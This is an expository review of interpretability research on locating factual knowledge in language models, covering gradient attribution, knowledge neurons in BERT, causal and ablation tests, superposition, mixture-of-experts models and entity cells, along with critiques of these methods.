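# Gradient-based, causal, attention-based and layer-wise methods for locating knowledge in language models

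## What it means to locate knowledge in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". It learned this fact during training, which adjusted millions or billions of numbers in the network until its predictions fitted a large body of text. Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which of those numbers, or which steps of the computation, the model depends on when it completes a given factual sentence. The interest is partly scientific, but there is also a practical reason. Models pick up errors and private details, and facts such as the name of a prime minister go out of date, so an engineer who knew where a fact was stored might hope to correct or delete it without training the model again.

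Most of this research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model holds a triple, researchers turn it into a sentence with a gap. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly. The paper's test set, LAMA, has one handwritten template per relation ("[S] was born in [O]"), and its largest part takes up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations from the public database Wikidata. The score depends on how high the model ranks the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The larger version of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, did about as well as a database that a conventional extraction system had built from sentences known to contain the facts. Petroni and colleagues regarded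 such scores as a lower bound, because a model that fails on the template sometimes succeeds with another wording.

The scores can also be too high. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), collects the evidence. Some answers are easy to guess from the wording of the question, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". Others change when a word is replaced with a synonym. For example, BERT gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". Both problems also affect localization, because an experiment usually starts from one prompt that the model completes correctly and then finds whatever produced that completion, which may include guesswork.

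### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. The description below covers the GPT type, which predicts the next word from the words before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full set of formulas.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses as an example a version of the Space Needle prompt with nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The subject takes up the first four, so the last subject token is "le". Many later experiments focus on this position.

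Each token then becomes a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two sublayers, attention and the MLP (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). Neither sublayer overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector and adds it:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

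x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalization, that modern models apply before each sublayer.

Each attention sublayer contains several heads, which move information between positions. At position *i*, a head gives each position *j* ≤ *i* an attention weight a_ij between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the sum over *j* of a_ij · x_j · W_OV, where W_OV is a matrix specific to the head. A separate pair of matrices produces the weights by scoring how well the vector at *i* matches the vector at *j*. The weights therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and W_OV determines what gets copied. In the example, a head at "of" could put most of its weight on "le" and copy some information about the Space Needle from the stream there.

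In a GPT-type model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "le" cannot depend on "is in the city of". Whatever the model computes at "le" is therefore about the Space Needle in general, since the prompt has not yet mentioned a city. In BERT, a token's vector can also depend on later tokens, which is one reason to be careful when applying results from one type of model to the other.

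The MLP sublayer handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron. A sublayer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "of", by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hase and colleagues, who worked mainly with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle".

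Because every sublayer adds to the stream, the logit for "Seattle" is a sum with one term for each head and each MLP sublayer at the final position, "of", and one for the original embedding. The sum is exact only if the final rescaling is held fixed, and it includes only direct contributions. An MLP sublayer's output at "le" may be important but has no term of its own in the sum, because it affects the answer only if a later head carries it to "of".

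Ablation captures such indirect effects. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, runs the rest of the model, and compares the probability of the answer before and after. A large drop suggests that the answer depended on the component for this prompt. However, zeroing may also put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, in which case the drop partly reflects that disruption. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, since a second component may supply the same information.

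### Parameters and activations

The matrices in this account are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes for a particular prompt, including the residual stream at each position, the outputs of the heads and the values of the neurons. Attention weights, despite their name, are also activations.

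A language model can retain a fact from one prompt to the next only in its parameters, yet most localization methods measure activations. In Hase and colleagues' example, adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 without changing any parameters. Researchers draw conclusions about parameters from experiments like this, but that inference needs an argument. Suppose the residual stream at "le", the last token of "Needle", is decisive after layer 15. The weights of layer 15 may have produced the decisive part, or layers 3 to 14 may have built it up and layer 15 just passed it along.

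In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied activations and weights separately. They first intervened on activations to see which ones a factual prediction depended on. They then changed weights to test whether the MLP sublayers that had stood out could be made to hold a new fact.

### The MLP sublayer as a key-value memory

Why would anyone look for facts in the MLP sublayers? They have the room: in a typical transformer they account for about two thirds of the parameters in the layers, and attention for the other third. There is also a reading of their formula that makes them look like a storage device. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the sublayer, without its constant terms, as

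FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the input vector, K the input matrix, V the output matrix and f the non-linear function. Each neuron owns one row of K, its key k_i, and one row of V, its value v_i. With the common choice of f that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone (ReLU), the formula becomes a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σ_i ReLU(x · k_i) · v_i

The better the input matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the sublayer adds to the stream. An earlier design called a neural memory has the same form, except that its coefficients must add up to 1.

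The algebra holds for any MLP sublayer of this kind, whether its weights are random or trained, so finding out what a trained model's keys and values contain requires experiments. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They randomly chose 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 text prefixes from the training data that best matched each neuron's key, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow. For instance, one key in layer 1 responded to prefixes that end in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, patterns based on topic, such as passages about television shows, were more common.

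The evidence about values is weaker. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix ranks the vocabulary, and Geva and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked token was the word that actually followed the key's best-matching prefix. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 percent but still leaves most neurons without a match.

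Single neurons usually did not determine a prediction either. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. In the remaining cases, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". The study therefore suggests that predictions come from many small contributions added together. It examined patterns in text rather than fact triples, and the idea that a particular neuron stores a particular fact came later.

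The search for "knowledge neurons" kept the single neuron as the unit of the key-value reading, while Meng and colleagues treated the whole output matrix as one associative memory. In their account, the key is the full vector of neuron activations that a subject such as "Space Needle" produces, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. A fact can then be located in a particular matrix without being located in any particular neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent models use a gated MLP sublayer with a third matrix. The two-matrix formula therefore fits these models only approximately.

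### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes it harder to locate a fact in a single neuron. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, or more generally than its activation space has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in that space.

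A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored in these directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active as well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and found that the result depended on how often the features were present. If all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur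 together, so they seldom interfere, and most facts about the world are rare in this sense.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so some crowding must occur in real models. This argument applies to the model's hidden vectors and doesn't establish how much any given MLP neuron is shared.

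Superposition complicates localization in two ways. A neuron with a high score for the Space Needle may take part in many unrelated predictions, so removing it harms those too. A fact that seems spread over hundreds of neurons may also occupy a single direction that no neuron lines up with. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find such directions. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a much larger set of features, few of them active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies them to Claude 3 Sonnet. Neurons remain a viable unit of analysis, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds little difference in interpretability between the two.

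### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The best-known localization experiments used dense models, in which every layer applies all of its weights to every token. Many recent models work differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of smaller networks called experts takes the place of each MLP sublayer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, a model with openly available weights, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). (Cao and colleagues also write of "dense" parameters, but they mean that knowledge is spread over vectors of numbers.)

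In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) say that frontier models have moved to a mixture-of-experts design, and they try to locate knowledge in individual experts. One of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, of which 8 are active per token. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and identified the experts that were more active when it answered correctly. They then ablated those experts by giving them the lowest router score, so that other experts took their place. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts made the model fail on more than 40 percent of the questions it had previously answered. However, the questions were obscure, and the method works only on facts that a model recalls unreliably. Facts that it recalls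 in every language may depend on many more components.

A result about a whole layer is also less informative in mixture-of-experts models. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) damaged a factual prediction with noise, then repaired it by restoring the output of one mixture-of-experts block. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a single expert accounted for 51.4 percent of the average repair at the chosen layer. In Mixtral, the expert they singled out did worse than the other active expert at the same layer, and only the pair chosen by the router stood out from other pairs. The layer mattered in both models, but the results pointed to a single expert in Qwen3 and to a pair of experts in Mixtral.

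### Four families of methods

Cao and colleagues sorted the methods for analysing where models represent knowledge into four families. Gradient-based methods score each neuron by calculating how strongly the answer responds to changes in its activation. Causal methods, such as causal tracing, alter activations and observe how the answer changes. Attention-based methods examine the attention heads, especially the weights they give to particular tokens. Layer-wise methods apply the same readout to each layer in turn, often using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the activations.

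The four categories group methods by the technique they use, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. A 2019 study by Lin and colleagues appears under both attention-based and layer-wise methods, and Cao and colleagues list Geva and colleagues' work as gradient-based although its main experiments rank inner products and use no gradients. Layer-wise methods also locate knowledge only to a layer, while the other three categories aim to locate it in neurons or attention heads.

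The survey drew a consensus from the studies available in 2023. Factual knowledge can be associated with the MLP sublayers of the middle or higher layers. Linguistic knowledge, such as which verb belongs to which subject, is spread over many attention heads, each of which handles at most one aspect of it. Lower layers tend to hold general, coarse information, and higher layers hold detailed, task-specific information. Cao and colleagues added that these findings came from particular kinds of knowledge and particular architectures, and they called the problem open. The location given for factual knowledge is also imprecise, since "middle or higher layers" rules out little more than the lowest layers.

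### Three meanings of "the fact is stored here"

In the consensus view, knowledge is "associated with" one component, "represented in" another and "stored in" a third, as if these were the same relation. Such phrases express at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A fact is *decodable* at a site if someone can read it from the activations there. Suppose a probe receives the vector at "le" after layer 10 and predicts the right city. To support the claim, the probe has to succeed on landmarks that were not in its training data and outperform a suitable control, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself with little help from the model. Even then, the city might be just as decodable at twenty other sites, so claiming that the information is concentrated at this one requires comparing it with the others. Neither the probe's success nor this comparison shows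 that the model uses the information.

A site is *causal* for a fact if intervening there changes the answer. Ablating the site tests whether it is necessary. Restoring its normal activation in an otherwise damaged run tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. These tests can disagree when two components do the same job, since each may be enough without being necessary. A causal claim therefore has to state the intervention, and it needs to be checked against the same intervention at comparable sites and against the intervention's effect on unrelated facts. A site whose removal destroys every prediction is causal for any particular fact only in the sense that the model needs it to predict anything.

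A site is *editable* for a fact if changing the weights there changes the fact. Only this claim is directly about parameters. To test it, researchers change weights at the site so that the model outputs Paris as the location of the Space Needle. They then check that the output is still Paris when the question is reworded, and that other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle. To show that the site is the right one to edit, they must also show that the same procedure works less well at other sites under the same limits on the size of the change.

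Researchers have often used successful edits to support causal claims about where a model stores knowledge. They locate a component, edit it, and take a successful edit as proof that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues dispute this inference. They argue that causal tracing identifies where activations carry a fact during a prediction, which is a separate question from where changing the weights works best. An edit may succeed in a layer that never held the original fact if it can override what other layers contribute.

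## Gradient attribution: the search for knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron in an MLP sublayer that helps a model express a particular fact. They reported about four such neurons per fact in BERT. They searched for them with gradients. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each neuron.

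### From gradients to integrated gradients

The gradient of an answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the probability changes when the activation changes slightly. This gradient can be zero even when the neuron matters a great deal. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.1 when a neuron's activation is 0, rises linearly to 0.9 as the activation increases to 2, and stays at 0.9 for higher activations. If the neuron's actual activation is 4, the gradient is zero, yet setting the activation to 0 would cut the probability by 0.8. The output is saturated, meaning that small changes in the activation no longer affect it.

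The softmax function makes saturation common in language models. The slope of a word's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.07 when p is 0.923 (the probability GPT-J gave to "Seattle"), and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Gradients therefore tend to be smallest for the facts to which a model assigns the highest probability.

Dai and colleagues based their score on integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. It averages the slope along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual activation, then multiplies that average by the distance between the two. In the Dublin example, the slope is 0.4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the distance, 4, gives 0.8, the full effect of the neuron.

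The same idea works for many neurons at once. Let F(a) be the probability of the answer as a function of a list of activations a = (a_1, …, a_n), and let α run from 0 to 1, so that αa moves in a straight line from zero to the actual values. By the chain rule,

dF(αa)/dα = Σ_i a_i · ∂F/∂a_i(αa)

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

F(a) − F(0) = Σ_i [ a_i · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i(αa) dα ]

The term in brackets is the integrated-gradients score of neuron *i*. The equation states a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Plain gradients lack this property, as the Dublin example shows.

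Completeness fixes the total, but its division among the neurons depends on the baseline and the path. A neuron that sits at 0.5 for every prompt can get credit for its ordinary value, because the zero baseline is unusual for it. The online essay *Interpretability*, which defends integrated gradients as a "decent attribution method", sketches a proof that only the straight-line path stays consistent across different coordinate descriptions of the activations.

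### The search procedure

Dai and colleagues used BERT-base-cased, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. They took their facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written templates for each relation, and kept the 34 relations that had at least four templates. This gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine phrasings per fact. Each prompt masks the object, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the answer has to be a single word.

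For every prompt, they scored all the neurons at the masked position, approximating the integral by a sum over 20 equally spaced points between zero and the actual activation. They kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the prompt's highest score. These could still include neurons that deal with syntax or with particular words. To filter those out, they compared paraphrases, assuming that prompts for the same fact share the neurons that express the fact but differ in the neurons that respond to the wording. They first kept the neurons selected for more than 70 percent of a fact's prompts. Then, for each relation, they moved this cutoff up or down in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5.

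The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the average fell in that range. Most of the neurons were in the topmost layers, partly because the search scored only neurons at the masked position. It could not find neurons that acted at the word "Ireland" and affected the mask through attention.

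### What the score measures

In the paper's formula, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when a single neuron has the activation w. The neuron's actual activation is w̄, and its score is

Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Substituting u = αw̄ turns this into the integral of P′(u) from 0 to w̄, which is

Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is exactly the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero while the others respond as usual. As printed, then, the formula describes the ablation of one neuron. Using gradients to calculate it is wasteful, since it takes 20 gradient computations instead of a single extra run of the model.

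The public code instead scales all 3,072 activations of a layer at the masked position together, from zero to their actual values, and obtains a score for each neuron in the layer from the same 20 steps. It then repeats this for the other 11 layers. The reported running time, 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, fits this joint version, which needs 9 × 12 × 20 = 2,160 gradient computations. Varying every neuron separately would need about 6.6 million, and finishing them in the same time would require one every two millionths of a second.

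Joint scaling changes what the scores mean, because each neuron's gradient now depends on the other neurons' scaled activations along the path. Two neurons, a and b, can show this. They are in the same layer, and each has an activation of 1.

| How the neurons combine | Drop from zeroing either one alone | Score of each under joint scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: P = min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
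| Both are necessary: P = a · b | 1 | 0.5 |

When either neuron is enough, single ablation misses both, because each covers for the other. Joint scaling weakens them at the same time and so gives each half the credit. When both are necessary, single ablation credits each neuron with the whole effect, and the two scores add up to twice the actual probability. Joint scaling respects completeness, but it cannot tell the two cases apart. A jointly computed score of 0.5 therefore does not predict what will happen if an experimenter removes that neuron. Joint scaling also stops at the edge of a layer. If the backup neuron sits in a different layer, it stays at full strength while the first one shrinks, and both scores are zero again. (Attribution patching, a later method, also uses gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions at once.)

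The path matters more when the response is more curved. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed the activations of individual neurons directly and found a linear relationship with the output. If the response is linear, the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so integrating it adds no information. This result for single neurons may not hold when a whole layer is scaled to zero, which is a much larger change.

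### What happened when Dai and colleagues changed the neurons

To test whether a fact's knowledge neurons affected the model's answer, Dai and colleagues set the neurons' activations to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 percent on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17 percent. These changes are relative, so a 29 percent fall takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may or may not change the model's top answer. On average, most of the correct answer's probability remained without these neurons.

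For comparison, they ranked neurons by activation alone and applied the same filters. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability by 1.47 percent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 percent. This baseline is easy to beat because an activation shows how strongly a neuron responds to the input but contains no information about the answer, so the ranking favours neurons that are active for almost any sentence. Consistent with this, two facts with different relations shared on average 1.92 of their roughly four comparison neurons, but only 0.09 of the neurons selected by attribution score.

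The zeroing test is also somewhat circular. The score measures, exactly or approximately, how the model's output changes as the activation moves from zero to its actual value, and the test sets the selected neurons to zero on prompts from the same collection. The doubling test is more informative because it moves the activations into a range that the score never covered.

Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average. Some of the neurons may therefore be associated with the relation "capital of" in general and have little to do with Ireland.

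Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. When a sentence contained both the subject and the object, with the object masked, the average activation was 0.485. It was 0.019 for sentences that contained only the subject, with random words masked, and −0.018 for unrelated sentences. A neuron that promotes city names in general could also produce this difference, since only the first group had the object behind the mask. But the neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had an average activation of 6.36 for a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and −0.30 for one that mentioned enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. Both sentences had the same word masked, so the neurons seem to have depended on the relation as well as the answer. However, these two sentences are from the extremes of a ranking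 for one fact.

The last experiments changed the model's weights. To replace an answer, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word embedding (the vector that represents the word in the model) from the output weights of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. They tried this on ten facts per relation. The model's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4 percent. With randomly chosen neurons, the figures were 4.7 and 0 percent. The result shows that the chosen neurons are active when the model is asked for the fact, but not that they had stored the old answer.

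They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among a relation's facts. Erasing place of birth raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation, but by only 1.1 percent for other relations. Erasing work location raised it by 141 percent for that relation and 10.1 percent for others. Zeroing 20 neurons can thus strongly affect one relation with fairly little effect on others, but this result does not distinguish individual facts within a relation.

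### The same search finds grammar

If the search is specific to factual knowledge, it should behave differently on something that is not a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tried it on grammatical number. Choosing "those horses" over "that horses" requires no information about the world. They took 1,000 sentences of this kind from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, and extracted 283 determiner-noun combinations. They inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences, which served as the paraphrases, and ran Dai and colleagues' procedure on BERT with the same thresholds.

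The procedure found two neurons. One, in the tenth of the twelve layers, appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". The other, in the eleventh layer, appeared for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". Neither appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural modifiers less likely and most singular ones more likely. This effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both".

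By the procedure's own measures, grammar was about as localized as facts. One measure is the share of prompts for which a neuron must be identified to be kept, set so that the search ends with 2 to 5 neurons. This share averaged between 62 and 78 percent for six sets of grammatical sentences and between 52 and 81 percent for six factual relations. The neurons for both also came from the same top layers. The method therefore returns a short list of neurons near the top of BERT for quite different kinds of regular predictions, so finding such a list for a fact does not show that the model has a special store for facts.

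The neurons did not match the grammatical rule exactly either. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflected which words tend to occur together, and that MLP sublayers hold "token expression patterns" that do not count as knowledge. The second conclusion depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after "the capital of Ireland is" helps the model answer correctly, whether or not one calls that knowledge.

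Their other objection is independent of definitions. Although zeroing the neurons moved the probabilities in the expected direction, it seldom changed which of the two words the model preferred. On the main set of sentences, the model's accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent, and this drop of 5.2 points was the largest in the four sets that they list. Whatever the two neurons contribute, the rest of the network can nearly always choose the right determiner without it. (Niu and colleagues went on to test weight edits by stricter standards, for instance whether a change to Canada's capital also works in the reverse direction, with poor results.)

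### Several sets of neurons for one fact

The paraphrase filter rests on the assumption that different phrasings of a fact activate the same knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Knowledge Localization*, using GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They ran the search separately for each phrasing and calculated a consistency score, the number of neurons found for at least two phrasings divided by the number found for any. If all phrasings led to the same neurons, the score would be 1.

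With Dai and colleagues' method, 44 percent of facts in GPT-2, 60 percent in Llama 2 and 84 percent in Llama 3 fell below the threshold for consistency. These facts had average consistency scores between 0.03 and 0.04, and the facts that passed averaged only 0.16 to 0.21. Two other localization methods gave similar results, and all three methods found inconsistent neurons for 77 percent of the facts in Llama 3.

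To check whether low consistency merely reflected noisy attribution scores, Chen, Cao and colleagues erased the neurons found for one phrasing and tested the model on the others. In GPT-2, the erasure worked about equally well on the original phrasing for inconsistent and consistent facts, with scores of 0.50 and 0.55 out of 1. On the other phrasings, it scored 0.09 for inconsistent facts and 0.47 for consistent ones. The neurons found for an inconsistent fact thus had a real effect, but mostly on the phrasing used to find them. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score on the other phrasings to 0.60, but tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

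Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that for such facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them are used. If so, the paraphrase filter keeps any small overlap between the neurons for different paraphrases and discards most of the neurons used to answer any particular question. The experiments used newer models that predict the next word, so they do not show how many of the BERT facts would fail the same test.

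A single fact can also have more than one set of neurons because of redundancy. Chen, Cao and colleagues reported this earlier in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2024), which adapted integrated gradients to multilingual models. They called such neurons degenerate, a term biologists use for different structures that can do the same job. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) explains that if several neurons carry the same fact, the model can still recover it from the others when any one of them is ablated, as in the first row of the table above.

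### Neurons that recur across facts

Although comparing paraphrases removes neurons that respond to one particular wording, it also fails to remove neurons that are influential in nearly every sentence, because all the paraphrases share them. Excluding those neurons requires comparing different facts.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Balogh had already identified 27 neurons there that seem to perform general functions, such as marking paragraph boundaries or pushing the prediction towards words like "the" and "in". On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt belonged to this group, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as Paris, Jupiter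 and Au, the symbol for gold.

Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, the opposite of the expected effect. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons favour common function words, so removing them lets through a factual signal that attention has already delivered. The paper compares them to "highway signs, not warehouses", meaning that they can strongly influence the model's output without storing the facts themselves.

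The distinction between influence and storage is sound and applies to every gradient-based method. The sign of the effect is harder to reconcile with the attribution formula, under which a high positive score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Zeroing the 20 neurons could raise it if the ranking also counted large negative scores, or if the neurons act differently together than individually.

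Applying this result to BERT would require further tests. Balogh studied one layer of one small model with 20 prompts, and calls it an open question whether the BERT neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the BERT neurons for facts with different relations, whereas Balogh found nearly the same neurons across facts. The last layer may also be a special case. Balogh found no comparable group of general-purpose neurons in the other 11 layers, and accepts earlier evidence that MLP sublayers in the middle of a model promote correct answers.

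### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

The best recent evidence for specific neurons comes from a search that did not use gradients. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular person, place or work, whatever is asked about it. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person. Their prompts kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues kept the fact the same and varied only the wording.

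At the last token of the entity's name, they expressed each neuron's activation as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about the entity. The score favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily. For 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

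Two interventions tested whether the neurons mattered. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by factors as low as −3. For the Obama neuron, a normalized measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention had an effect specific to the neuron's entity and left the model otherwise stable. However, multiplying by −3 is more drastic than removing the neuron, because it reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its strength. The result therefore does not show that the model would fail to recall facts about Obama if the neuron's activation were merely set to zero.

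The injection experiment avoids this problem. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", set the activations at that position to an average over many entities, and then activated a single entity's neurons. For example, they would ask "Who is the spouse of X?" with the Obama neuron switched on. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens. The success rate was 63.3 percent with the right neurons, against 1.8 percent both with the average alone and with a different entity's neurons. A single neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, compared with 42 for five neurons.

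This is far more specific than anything in the BERT experiments, and the wrong-neuron control is a much harder comparison than ranking by activation. Many different spellings of a name, and even different scripts, also led to the same neuron, as "Paris" did in several languages. The results have limits, some of which Yona and colleagues point out. They chose the injection strength separately for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200, which makes the success rate somewhat optimistic. A few pairs in their list of neurons also suggest sensitivity to the name. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the search measured the activations.

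The result does not carry over well to other model families either. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test, and the injection worked for only 5 of those. It worked more often in OLMo-7B, for 23 of 37. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same neuron.

An entity cell also differs from a knowledge neuron. It relates to Barack Obama rather than to the fact that his spouse is Michelle. Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point through which the model reaches facts that may be spread over many later components. Their results support the existence of highly specific neurons in at least one model and place them in early layers at the subject position, which Dai and colleagues' search left out. The results do not show where the model gets the spouse's name.

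### From single words to longer answers

Dai and colleagues' score requires the probability of a single word, so it can't be used for most real questions. The search is also slower in larger models. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* identifies the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to neuron-level attribution and proposes a static method that needs less. It also looks for "query neurons", which activate the "value neurons" that contribute directly to a prediction.

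Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, keep integrated gradients but change the task. They turn each question into a multiple-choice question, with wrong options drawn from the same field, and instruct the model to reply with only the letter of the right option. The answer can then be any length, because the score depends only on the probability of one letter. They use three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that no letter is tied to a particular answer. Their main model, Llama-2-7B, has gated MLP sublayers, in which one set of values multiplies another. They compute the gradient with respect to the values that the gate multiplies, because this worked better in their tests than using the gate itself.

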